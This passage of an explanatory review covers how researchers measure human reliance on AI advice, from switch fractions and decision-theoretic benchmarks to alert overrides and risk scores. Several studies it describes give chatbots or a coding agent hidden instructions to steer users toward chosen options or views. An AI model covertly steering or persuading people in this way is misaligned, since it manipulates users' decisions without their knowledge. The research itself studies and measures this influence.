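| Accuracy on initial disagreements | 65% | 53% | 28% |
| RAIR | 65% | 58% | 27% |
| RSR | 67% | 41% | 27% |

People who underestimated themselves agreed and switched about as often as people who judged themselves accurately, but their final accuracy was 11 points higher. The two groups differed significantly in both kinds of accuracy and in RSR, but not in RAIR. According to He and colleagues, the underestimators did better mainly because they kept more of their right answers when the advice was wrong.

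The gap in accuracy is partly due to how the researchers formed the groups. Suppose two people each guess that they got four questions right. The one who actually got five counts as an underestimator, and the one who got three counts as an overestimator. Good luck therefore moves people into the left-hand column and bad luck moves them into the right-hand one. The table shows that measuring agreement and switching can miss a large difference in results, but it doesn't show that modesty makes people better at using advice.

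What happened next illustrates both points. Between the batches, everyone answered four more questions, and half of the participants also received a tutorial that gave the right answers and explained their mistakes. Among the 37 underestimators who had the tutorial, the averages changed as follows:

| | First batch | Second batch |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | 68% | 70% |
| Switch fraction | 47% | 48% |
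| Final accuracy | 73% | 55% |
| RAIR | 68% | 45% |
| RSR | 72% | 30% |

Accuracy fell by 18 points, but anyone who looked only at agreement and switching would have concluded that nothing had happened. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have led these people to think they were better than the AI, or to lose faith in it after seeing its mistakes. Either change should have made them switch less, but they didn't switch less.

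Luck is a simpler explanation. These people were in the group partly because they had done unusually well on the first six questions, so their scores would probably have fallen even without the tutorial. In their analysis, He and colleagues compared these people with their own earlier results rather than with similar people who had no tutorial. When they compared everyone who had the tutorial with everyone who did not, they found no significant effect of the tutorial on any measure in the second batch.

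Because there are four answer options, a person and a model can choose different wrong answers. This counts as an initial disagreement, so it affects the switch fraction and accuracy on initial disagreements, but not RAIR or RSR, since there was no right answer to keep or adopt.

A second experiment shows how RAIR and RSR can help explain a change in switching. In *To Err Is AI!*, He, Bharos and Gadiraju (2024) asked 234 people to judge two batches of ten hotel reviews with an AI that was right on eight in each batch. Between the batches, most participants looked for errors in the AI's advice and explanations, an exercise the researchers hoped would teach them when to rely on the AI.

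After the exercise, the average switch fraction fell from 34% to 28%, which alone could mean either healthy scepticism or more rejection of good advice. RAIR fell from 38% to 30% and RSR from 64% to 61%, so people seem to have rejected more right advice without getting better at resisting wrong advice. Final accuracy fell from 67% to 63%. The fall in accuracy was statistically significant, but the changes in switching, RAIR and RSR were not when the researchers pooled everyone who had done the exercise.

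### Too few wrong answers, or too many

RAIR and RSR each use only some of a person's disagreements with the model, so they are even less precise than the switch fraction. Ana's RSR comes from 13 tasks and has a 95% range of about 27% to 81%. Even after 100 questions, the 25-point gap between how often she switches to right advice and how often she switches to wrong advice could be due to chance.

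Both experiments by He and colleagues had only two tasks with wrong advice in each batch. Someone whose initial answers are right half the time would have a 25% chance of getting both tasks wrong at first, in which case their RSR couldn't be calculated. They would have a 50% chance of getting exactly one right at first, in which case their RSR would depend on a single decision and could only be 0 or 100%.

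How researchers score people who have no RSR, because they had no right answer to keep, can distort the averages. On a yes-or-no task, each person's switch fraction must lie between RAIR and 1 − RSR. After the exercise in the hotel-review experiment, RAIR averaged 30% and 1 − RSR averaged 39%, but the switch fraction averaged 28%, below both. Averaging over different people can produce a small mismatch, but so would giving an RSR of zero to everyone who had no right answer to keep. If that happened, RSR would partly measure how often people were right before they saw any advice, and the differences in RSR in the 2023 experiment might be exaggerated.

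Experimenters often pick tasks on which the model fails, so that they have enough wrong advice to study. Schemmer and colleagues' model was 86% accurate, but they chose reviews so that it was right on exactly half. This makes RSR more precise but final accuracy less realistic. If the errors of people who saw no explanation were independent of the model's, their rates of switching would lower their accuracy by about one point on the chosen reviews, which is close to the actual fall. With advice that was right 86% of the time, the same rates would raise their accuracy by about nine points. A reader who saw only the experiment's accuracy figures might wrongly conclude that the model was useless to these people.

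A balanced test set can also change behaviour. People who learn that half of the advice is wrong will probably follow less of it, so their RAIR and RSR may not apply to a better model. Schemmer and colleagues reduced this risk by giving no feedback during the main task.

All of these measures also require a known right answer. If the official answer to a yes-or-no question is wrong, a researcher will count a helpful switch as a harmful one. Raees and Papangelis point out that most experiments use classification tasks with a fixed answer, but generative AI output often has no single correct version.

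### How researchers choose between the measures

Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten took the traditional view of appropriate reliance, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used that of Cabitza and colleagues. Only five reported accuracy on initial disagreements. Interventions improved appropriate reliance in seven of the experiments, worsened it in five, and had no clear effect in six. Some of this variation in results may come from the different definitions.

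Thirteen of the experiments measured over-reliance separately, but only eight measured under-reliance. Reporting only over-reliance is risky, because the easiest way to reduce it is to stop people from following advice at all. If a warning label made Ana reject all advice that contradicted her, her over-reliance in cases of disagreement would fall from 46% to zero, but her final accuracy would also fall, from 79% to 65%.

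## Is it a mistake to follow advice that turns out to be wrong?

Researchers who judge reliance by its outcome can mistake bad luck for bad judgement. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) asks whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the outcome was unlucky. It also describes two imaginary bank loan applications with identical details. A model predicts that neither borrower will default, but one does. Judged by outcome, a loan officer who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately in one case and over-relied on it in the other, although nobody could have told the two cases apart.

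Fok and Weld call this standard "outcome-graded" reliance. They prefer a "strategy-graded" standard, under which people should follow a model when they can expect it to do better than they would, and reject its advice otherwise. This expectation depends on what they know. For example, a camera's automatic exposure is usually accurate but can fail in snow. An experienced photographer who leaves it on in a snowy landscape makes a foreseeable error. But if it fails in an ordinary scene for no visible reason, the photographer could not have foreseen the error, and leaving it on was still the right choice.

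*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) measures reliance on AI using statistical decision theory, in which the best choice is the one with the highest expected payoff, however it turns out.

### The best policy can have an RSR of zero

Ana disagreed with the model on 41 of her 100 tasks. The model was right on 28 of these and she was right on 13. If nothing about a task reveals which of them is right, the model is 68% likely to be right in every disagreement, and Ana's best policy is to switch all 41 times. She would gain 28 right answers, lose 13 and finish with 80.

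No other policy has a higher expected score. Yet Ana would keep none of her 13 right answers, so her RSR would be zero and her over-reliance in disagreements would be 100%. A researcher who saw these figures might train her to be more sceptical. Each time she then kept her own answer, her expected score would fall by about a third of a right answer.

Her RAIR of 100% would reveal that she always switched, but not whether that was sensible.

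### Over-relying and under-relying at once

Guo and colleagues also argue that outcome-based definitions lead to contradictions. In many studies, people who get a model's advice do better than people working alone but worse than the model alone. They would have scored higher by always following the model, which suggests under-reliance. But researchers who label each decision by its outcome sometimes find that most of the lost accuracy came from accepting wrong advice, which suggests over-reliance.

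Ana's actual record fits both descriptions. She finished with 79 right answers, one fewer than if she had always followed the model. Yet 13 of her 21 errors matched wrong advice, and the other 8 came from rejecting right advice. A researcher who counts every task would conclude that over-reliance was her main problem.

This isn't necessarily a contradiction, because Ana can follow the model too readily on some tasks and too reluctantly on others. These tendencies conflict only if someone has to decide whether she relies on the model too much or too little overall. Designers often have to decide this so they know whether to encourage or discourage reliance.

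### The baseline and the benchmark

Guo and colleagues treat Ana's initial answer and the model's advice as two recommendations, and her final answer as a choice between them. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the model's answer when the two differ. The switch fraction estimates this probability, so Ana's reliance level is about 63%.

They then compare her with an imaginary rational decision-maker, who sees the same tasks and knows how likely each recommendation is to be right, given everything visible. Suppose that Ana's tasks are to decide whether product reviews are positive, and that the model often misreads sarcasm. Of the 41 reviews on which they disagree, 11 are obviously sarcastic, and Ana is right on 10 of those. On the other 30, the model is right on 27. Three scores describe what was possible:

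- The rational baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always keeping one's own answer (65 right) or always following the model (80 right). Here it is 80.
- The rational benchmark is the expected score of the rational decision-maker, who follows the model on the 30 ordinary reviews and keeps Ana's answer on the 11 sarcastic ones. Adding the 52 tasks that Ana and the model both got right gives 52 + 27 + 10 = 89.
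- The benchmark at a fixed reliance level is the best expected score with the same number of switches that the person made. With 26 switches, the rational decision-maker would use them all on ordinary reviews and score 85.8 on average.

The rational decision-maker switches on 30 of 41 disagreements, or 73%. Guo and colleagues call this rate the appropriate reliance level. Ana switches on only 63%, so by their definition she under-relies on the model, even though most of her wrong answers matched the model's wrong advice.

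Even the rational decision-maker would follow wrong advice on three ordinary reviews and reject right advice on one sarcastic review, because those four errors can't be foreseen. Ana switched to wrong advice six times. At most three of those switches were on ordinary reviews, so at least three were on sarcastic ones, and she could have foreseen those mistakes if she knew that the model had trouble with sarcasm.

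### Reliance loss and discrimination loss

Write R₀ for the rational baseline, R for the rational benchmark, Rₘ for the benchmark at the person's own reliance level, and B for the person's actual score. Guo and colleagues divide the gap between R and B into two parts:

Reliance loss = (R − Rₘ) / (R − R₀)

Discrimination loss = (Rₘ − B) / (R − R₀)

Reliance loss is the payoff lost by switching too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the payoff lost by switching on the wrong tasks, because Rₘ and B involve the same number of switches. Both are shares of R − R₀, the most anyone could gain by combining the two recommendations instead of sticking to the better one.

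Ana got 10 fewer right answers than the benchmark. She lost 3.2 of them by switching too rarely and 6.8 by switching on the wrong reviews. Dividing each by R − R₀, which is 9, gives a reliance loss of 0.36 and a discrimination loss of 0.76. These add up to more than 1 because she scored below the baseline.

Guo and colleagues measure these losses in payoff rather than in percentage points of reliance, because the wrong level of reliance does not always lower the payoff. If Ana and the model were each right in half of their disagreements, and Ana had no clue which of them was right in a given case, her expected score would be the same at any switch fraction from 0 to 100%.

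A simpler comparison tests whether Ana can tell good advice from bad, without any assumption about sarcasm. If she had chosen her 26 switches at random, she would have averaged about 74.5 right answers. She got 79, which suggests that she could partly tell the difference, although someone choosing at random would do at least that well about 11% of the time.

### Three experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied their method to three published experiments. In one, from Lai and Tan's *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, and the model was right 87.0%. People who saw the model's predictions were right 61.9% of the time, or 74.6% if they also read how accurate the model was.

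In the reanalysis, the rational benchmark was only slightly higher than the model's own score. People's unaided answers were barely better than guesses, so even a rational decision-maker could gain little from them. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying whether people and a model can do better together than either alone. Researchers can sometimes check for this problem before running an experiment. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a similar benchmark to calculate the most that any information, such as an explanation, could improve performance.

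Lai and Tan's figures show that people were poor at choosing which predictions to reject. One group, which saw a heatmap highlighting the words with the most weight in the model, followed the model on 78.7% of reviews and was right on 72.5%. If the model was right on 87%, then out of every 100 predictions, they rejected about 18 right ones and 3 wrong ones. Rejecting the same number at random would have caught almost as many wrong predictions.

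According to the reanalysis, people who saw the heatmap and people who read the model's accuracy had similar reliance loss, but those who read the accuracy had less discrimination loss. This is surprising, because the accuracy figure was the same for every review, so it could not show which predictions were wrong. Knowing the accuracy may have helped people judge how sure they needed to be before overruling the model.

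*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) used a model about as accurate as people. In one of its tasks, groups of about 100 people answered 20 multiple-choice questions from preparation material for the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The model was right on 65% of the questions, and people in a pilot study were right on 67%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence scored 20.1% higher, in relative terms, than people working alone, and also scored higher than the model.

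Explanations brought no further improvement. They made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues interpreted as over-reliance. Guo and colleagues agree that people followed the model more often than the rational decision-maker would have, but this accounted for very little of their loss, nearly all of which was discrimination loss. If so, making people more sceptical in general would hardly have helped, because they needed to know which answers to doubt. Guo and colleagues suggest designing explanations that show when the model tends to be right.

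In the remaining experiment, published in 2021, Riccardo Fogliato, Alexandra Chouldechova and Zachary Lipton compared one-step and two-step designs for predicting rearrests and found no clear difference in accuracy. In the reanalysis, people who answered before seeing the advice had less reliance loss and slightly more discrimination loss. Answering first may therefore have brought their overall reliance closer to the appropriate level without helping them recognise good advice. This finding is less secure than the others because an appendix that repeats the analysis with a different estimate of the benchmark describes the difference in reliance loss the other way round. The same appendix states that all the conclusions held.

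### How much did each case reveal?

The hardest part of the method is estimating the rational benchmark. In Ana's example, we assumed that sarcasm was the only clue. In a real experiment, every review or exam question may be different, so researchers can't count how often the model is right on identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower limit for the benchmark.

For the upper limit, they treat the results in the data as if they were fully predictable. The rational decision-maker then picks the right answer whenever either recommendation is right. This is called overfitting, and it brings back the hindsight that the method was meant to remove. The estimate for Ana depends heavily on the assumption:

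| What the tasks reveal | Rational benchmark | Best score with 26 switches | Lost by switching too rarely | Lost by switching on the wrong tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 74.5 | 5.5 | None (Ana's 79 is higher) |
| Whether a review is sarcastic | 89 | 85.8 | 3.2 | 6.8 |
| Which answer is right | 93 | 91 | 2 | 12 |

With perfect hindsight, discrimination loss looks six times as large as reliance loss, partly because it now includes errors that nobody could have foreseen. Some of the large discrimination loss in the LSAT result may consist of such errors, since Guo and colleagues' main analysis uses the upper limit and the experiment had only 20 questions.

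For the lower limit, they sort similar cases into groups and calculate the best choice for each group. Very small groups would cause the same overfitting, so they check the result on data they set aside, and they report that their conclusions hold there. But if they set aside individual responses rather than whole questions, the same 20 questions would appear in both sets, and the check would miss some of the overfitting.

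The formulas also become unstable when the benchmark is close to the baseline, as in the hotel-review experiment, because they then divide both losses by a very small number. If the tasks reveal nothing, the formulas divide by zero.

Even an accurate benchmark can be too strict. The rational decision-maker knows how often the model misreads sarcasm, but Ana may never have had a chance to find out. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) describes a more lenient alternative, which assumes only the knowledge available to the decision-maker, such as labelled examples they have already seen. By that standard, an error counts as foreseeable only if the person could have foreseen it from what they knew.

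### Payoffs and unaided answers

Researchers who use the method must also decide how good or bad each outcome is. Suppose a model flags possible tumours that a doctor does not see, and one in five of these flags is right. If missing a tumour is ten times as bad as ordering an unnecessary test, the doctor should follow every flag. Over ten flags, ignoring them would miss two tumours, which is as bad as 20 unnecessary tests. Following them would lead to only eight unnecessary tests. A researcher who labelled these decisions by outcome would record those eight tests as over-reliance, even though following each flag was the best choice.

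Counting right answers is also a payoff rule, one that treats all errors as equally bad. With Guo and colleagues' method, researchers at least have to state their rule, but the choice of rule can affect the results. In the rearrest experiment, people estimated the probability of rearrest and also gave a yes-or-no answer. Guo and colleagues conclude that people were better at estimating probabilities, but they scored both tasks as 1 minus the squared error. Under that rule, always answering "50%" scores 0.75, while guessing yes or no at random averages 0.5, so part of the apparent advantage may come from the scoring.

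The method also requires people's unaided answers. In the hotel-review and LSAT experiments, people saw the advice from the start, so Guo and colleagues modelled the human recommendation as a draw from the answers people give to the same question. This works for averages but can't show whether a particular person gave up their own answer. Recording each person's initial answer avoids this problem, but asking for it can reduce reliance on the advice. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the method does not suit numerical estimates, because their decision-maker must choose one of the two recommendations, whereas people making estimates often settle on a value in between.

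### The case for judging by outcomes

Outcome-based definitions of appropriate reliance remain common. Liao uses one in the talk *Facilitating Appropriate Reliance on AI*, and *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats meeting such a definition as the optimal target.

RAIR and RSR are popular partly because they are simple. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) describes appropriate reliance as useful because researchers can measure it from data on how people use a system. They can calculate RAIR and RSR without estimating what an ideal decision-maker would have known.

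Outcome-based measures also record the harm that occurred. A patient whose cancer goes undetected is no better off because the doctor had good reason to believe the model. A hospital that wants to know how many diagnoses its doctors got wrong because of wrong advice should count them all, including those where no doctor could have known the advice was wrong. Even if training doctors can't prevent these errors, improving the model might.

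Unforeseeable errors also matter less when researchers compare groups. If two randomly assigned groups see the same tasks and the same advice, both face the same unforeseeable errors. If RAIR and RSR are both higher in one group by more than chance would explain, its members were better at telling good advice from bad, and researchers can establish this without a benchmark.

The benchmark helps us estimate how much better people could have done. If sarcasm is the only clue, even the rational decision-maker would switch to right advice 96% of the time and to wrong advice 23% of the time, a gap of 73 percentage points. Ana's gap of 25 points should therefore be compared with 73 rather than a perfect 100.

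## How is reliance measured at work and with chatbots and AI agents?

Suppose Jonas, who owns a chain of shops, asks an AI agent (a program that can carry out a long task by itself) whether last year's discounts paid off. The agent cleans the sales records, chooses a way to compare the shops, writes the code and returns a three-page report. Jonas changes two things in the report and sends it to his partners.

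An agreement or switch fraction is hard to calculate for this job. Jonas never wrote down his own answer, so there are no initial disagreements to count. The advice is free text, and the agent may change its recommendation after he objects. He chose to use the agent for this job but not for others, perhaps because he was unsure or in a hurry, so a record of his sessions is not a fair sample of his decisions. The job also involved dozens of small choices, most of which he never noticed. Some, such as whether to leave out a week when a shop flooded, have no single right answer, so nobody can calculate his RAIR or RSR.

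Researchers have handled these problems by randomising what an agent recommends, coding conversations by hand, and using the records that workplace software already keeps.

### A coin flip instead of an initial answer

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied a job much like Jonas's. Joren and Tamkin work at Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and Herdagdelen was in its Fellows Program. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what caused what. Each participant spent about an hour analysing data for an invented farming cooperative with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Participants had to estimate how much an advisory service raised farms' productivity, then recommend whether to extend it to all farms or end it.

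The job included five decisions, each with two defensible options, which Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists:

| Decision | One option | Other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield per unit of operating cost | Crop yield per hectare |
| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences in their levels | Compare their changes over time |
| Which farms to assess | All members | Only farms enrolled in the service |
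| How to weight farms | By production | Equally |
| What to recommend | End the service | Extend it |

A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The researchers put this preference, which they call a lean, in hidden instructions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German trade report, they also instructed the agent to stay honest, never falsify data, and change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know the agent had a lean.

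On the first four decisions, the analysts went with the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Herdagdelen and colleagues had registered four estimates:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | 72 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | 17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that did not fit one's own estimate | 23 points | 0.110 |
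| Switching away from a side already taken | 53 points | < 0.001 |

The first estimate is that analysts chose a given option 72 percentage points more often when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative. This is equivalent to the 86% figure, which is 50% plus half of 72. If no analyst chose an option because the agent favoured the other one, the agent's preference determined the choice in about 72% of these decisions.

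The fourth estimate comes closest to a switch fraction. Analysts who had already taken a side on a decision were 53 points more likely to abandon that side if the agent favoured the other one than if it agreed with them. The analysts whose agent agreed with them serve as a control for people who would have changed their minds anyway, which an ordinary switch fraction lacks. The effect was smaller than the 72 points for all four decisions, which suggests that the agent had most influence where analysts had no view yet, although chance could explain some of the gap.

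The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a much smaller effect that was not statistically significant. By then, the analysts had an estimate of the service's benefit and could compare it with the cooperative's requirement, a gain of about 3 to 4%. But the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, the leans on the four earlier decisions predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The 82% is imprecise because only fifty people were spread across sixteen possible combinations of leans. Still, a researcher who recorded only whether people accepted the agent's final recommendation would probably have missed most of the agent's influence.

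### What the trial can show without right answers

The coin flips show that the agent's leans changed people's decisions. They don't show over-reliance in the usual sense, because both options were defensible and an analyst who followed the agent made no error. They also don't show how much the agent influenced a particular person, because an analyst with fixed opinions would match all four leans by luck about 6% of the time, or about three people in fifty.

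The trial also can't show how far the analysts trusted the agent. Some may have found its arguments convincing, and others may have gone along because either option was acceptable and arguing takes time. The cooperative was fictional, so a poor choice would have hurt nobody. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that analysts' experience, expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the agent's influence. But the trial had only 50 people, and nearly all of them followed the agent most of the time, so it had little chance of detecting such differences.

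The analysts may have had good reason to rely on the agent for the rest of the job. In the same report, 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. Work without AI also took longer (a median of 90 minutes instead of 65). People who find an agent dependable on matters they can check may also trust it on matters they can't.

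When asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% of the analysts repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. Turner concludes that asking people how much they relied on AI gives an incomplete picture of its influence.

That conclusion is fair, but KIberblick's headline, "Experts follow the agent without noticing" (translated), goes further than the evidence. People justifying a choice normally give their reasons without saying who suggested them. The analysts also remembered most of their decisions accurately. Finding out whether they had noticed the agent's influence would require asking them which option they would have chosen without the agent.

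The researchers registered their plan only after the first 17 analysts had started, which is one weakness of the trial. A flexible analysis is unlikely to have created an effect as large as 72 points, but the two uncertain results call for more caution.

### Turning a conversation into numbers

Most researchers who study chatbots keep the two-step design and let people talk to the chatbot between their first and final answers. The researchers then have to decide what the chatbot advised. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (Ren, 2026) used this design with 342 students at a Chinese university, who each answered 24 four-option reasoning questions. A third worked alone. The others gave an initial answer, pasted the question into ChatGPT and could ask up to two follow-up questions before giving a final answer. Half of these students also had to write down their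 own reasons, and what would make them reject ChatGPT's answer, before they finished.

Two coders read each conversation and recorded the last option that ChatGPT explicitly recommended before the student's final answer. They rarely disagreed about whether that option was right (Cohen's kappa was 0.91). This reduces each transcript to a letter from A to D, so researchers can count agreement and switching as usual. Ren calls a switch a revision towards the AI's advice.

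Using only the last recommendation can hide cases where the chatbot switched to the student's answer. Suppose a student first answers B, ChatGPT recommends C, the student objects, and ChatGPT then recommends B. The coders would record that the student and ChatGPT agreed throughout. Recording the first recommendation too would show whether the student or ChatGPT changed answers.

| | ChatGPT | ChatGPT with written reflection |
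|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's recommendation was right | 66.3% | 67.0% |
| Student's final answer was right | 72.4% | 75.1% |
| Student gave ChatGPT's answer when it was wrong | 62.4% | 39.7% |
| Student revised towards ChatGPT's answer | 58.6% | 46.8% |
| Published "behavioral reliance" | 59% | 47% |
| Lowest agreement fraction the other figures allow | 81% | 68% |

Ren defines "behavioral reliance" as the agreement fraction, but the published values are too low for that. In the first group, ChatGPT was wrong on 33.7% of tasks, and students gave its wrong answer on 62.4% of those, or 21% of all tasks. That leaves at most 12.7% of tasks on which students were right and ChatGPT was wrong. Students were right on 72.4% of tasks overall, so they matched a right recommendation on at least 59.7%. Agreement was therefore at least 59.7% + 21%, or about 81%. The published values match the revision rates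 almost exactly, so they are probably mislabeled revision rates.

Ren reports the revision rates as shares of "trials", but it is unclear whether that means all trials or only those where the student initially disagreed with ChatGPT. If it means all trials, students in the first group must have initially disagreed with ChatGPT on at least 59% of them. Students working alone were right on 65.8% of questions, so they would have disagreed with ChatGPT on only about 53% if their mistakes were independent of ChatGPT's and all wrong options were equally tempting. The rates are therefore more likely to be shares of initial disagreements, which would make them switch fractions.

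Written reflection reduced how often students gave ChatGPT's wrong answer from 21% of all tasks to about 13%, but accuracy rose by less than 3 percentage points. Students must therefore have sometimes replaced ChatGPT's wrong answer with a different wrong one, or rejected right answers they would otherwise have accepted.

Ren also asked students after each task how much ChatGPT had influenced them. Among students who didn't write reflections, these ratings correlated only weakly with whether the final answer matched ChatGPT's (0.24, compared with 0.51 among those who did), perhaps partly because some answers matched by coincidence. Ren's claim that students underestimated their reliance is doubtful because it is based on comparing standardised scores, which show only how students rank relative to one another.

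### Counting changed decisions when no answer is right

*Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026) measured switching on a question with no right answer. In the study, 407 people in the UK read about an invented city that planned a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants approved or rejected this budget and rated their confidence in the experts from 0 to 100. They then talked to a GPT-5.4 assistant that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and answered both questions again.

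All participants received the same arguments, but in one of four styles. The assistant was either neutral or warm (using praise and emojis), and it either did or did not relate its explanations to the participant's work or hobbies.

The assistant never recommended a decision, but it argued that the budget was too high, so Yazan and colleagues counted a change from approval to rejection as following its advice. Across the four styles, 54 to 60% of those who had first approved the budget switched to rejecting it. This is a switch fraction with one decision per person, and it can be measured even when the decision has no right answer.

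The assistant's style did not detectably change how often people switched, but it did change their confidence in the experts. Confidence fell most with the neutral assistant that left out personal references. The drop was about 7 points smaller on the 100-point scale with warmth alone or personal references alone, but with both it was roughly as large as with the neutral assistant. As in Rechkemmer and Yin's experiment, a shift of a few points may have been too small to change a yes-or-no decision.

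People who rated the assistant as more competent switched more often, but they gave these ratings after deciding. People who reported knowing more about AI rated the assistant as less competent but switched more often.

The experiment by Yazan and colleagues does not establish their suggestion that people are more likely to defer to an AI assistant than to an expert, because the assistant always spoke last and the experts never replied. A human critic with the same arguments might have changed as many minds. The experiment also had no group that reconsidered the budget without the assistant. Of those who first rejected the budget, 9.5% later approved it, which shows that some people change their minds even against the assistant's arguments.

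When a chatbot discusses several options, researchers can ask people to rate each one before and after the conversation. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues used this method in an experiment described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026). Their 233 participants rated four options for decisions such as choosing a fitness tracker or handling a quarrel with a friend. Some chatbots had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option, and they raised the share of people who preferred a worse option by up to 38 percentage points. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of people called the two kinds of misleading chatbot helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Although the misleading chatbots were rated lower, a company that relied on helpfulness ratings would have had little warning of the harm.

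### Choosing whether to ask

The students and the flood-barrier participants had to use the chatbot. In daily life, people choose when to consult one, so its influence depends on both how often they ask and how often they follow its answer. The same was true in Shaw and Nave's experiment, where using the chatbot was optional.

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) shows how large the difference can be. The field experiment gave 3,160 people access to a chatbot for eight weeks. With some participants, the chatbot argued against their view on an economic policy, but only when the topic came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them then had a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

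| | Change in attitude | Change on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points |

Kalla concludes that experiments that make people hold a persuasive conversation probably overstate the political risk, since a chatbot can't force its users into one. The small effect doesn't necessarily mean that people resisted the hidden arguments, because many may rarely have raised the topic. The results also may not apply to people who ask a chatbot for help with a decision, since the results concern political attitudes and these people bring up the subject themselves.

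### Overridden medical alerts

Organisations that can't run experiments often have records of how staff responded to a system. Some of the oldest come from hospital software that warns doctors about prescriptions. Most of these programs follow fixed rules instead of learning from data, but their records raise the same problems. In a 2006 review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts.

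An override rate is the share of alerts that a clinician dismisses. It resembles the share of disagreements in which a person keeps their own answer, because the software usually shows an alert only when it detects a possible problem with an order. Clinicians may be right to override 90% of alerts if most are irrelevant, so a high rate does not necessarily indicate distrust.

Nanji, Slight and colleagues tested this in *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients* (2014). Clinicians in their study overrode 53% of about 157,000 alerts. The researchers then judged whether a sample of the overrides was appropriate. Two kinds of alert had almost the same override rate:

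| | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Inappropriate overrides, as a share of all alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient allergy | 77% | 92% | 6% |
| Dose or drug unsuitable for the patient's kidneys | 78% | 12% | 69% |

Clinicians were right to dismiss most allergy alerts and wrong to dismiss most kidney alerts, and the override rate can't tell these cases apart.

Workload also affects how often people accept a system's advice. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues reported in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (2017) that clinicians became about 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. A hospital that adds new alerts may therefore see doctors override the old ones more often, even if their opinion of the old alerts hasn't changed. Liability can have the opposite effect,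 since a doctor may follow an alert to avoid blame if the patient is harmed.

Doctors can also override advice that would have helped them. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which radiologists often rejected an AI tool's confident predictions. The tool outperformed two-thirds of them, but access to it did not improve their average performance.

### Judges and risk scores

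In many American courts, a program estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or be arrested again if released before trial, and judges may depart from its recommendation. The right answer is available only for defendants who are released, because the court can later see whether they returned. Nobody learns what a defendant kept in jail would have done if released.

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang developed a way to estimate the missing outcomes. They found that 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random ones. The other 10% did better. A judge who often overrides the algorithm might belong to either group.

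Judges also depart from a program's recommendations for reasons other than distrust. They hear lawyers' arguments and facts that the program lacks. The public may also blame a judge who releases someone against the program's recommendation if that person commits a crime, while a needless detention attracts less attention. A judge worried about blame might follow every recommendation to detain and reject many recommendations to release, whatever they think of the program.

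Agreement is also hard to interpret, because judges released low-risk defendants long before they had scores. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2023), Imai, Jiang and colleagues addressed this by analysing a trial in which judges received a risk assessment only for randomly chosen cases. The assessment had little overall effect on their decisions. Court records alone could have shown high agreement and made it look as if judges relied heavily on the assessment.

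### A fault in a child-welfare score

De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a model that sometimes gave wrong advice by accident. The model shows staff at a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a risk score for each report of possible abuse or neglect, and the staff decide which reports to investigate. For the highest scores, investigation is the default, and staff need a supervisor's approval to skip it.

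A technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so staff sometimes saw a wrong score. The researchers later calculated the scores the model should have produced and compared how often staff followed correct and incorrect scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it.

This evidence is valuable because the errors occurred in real decisions about families. Staff had other information, including the caller's account, and could notice when a score did not fit it. General trust in the model would not explain why staff responded differently to right and wrong scores, since both looked the same on the screen.

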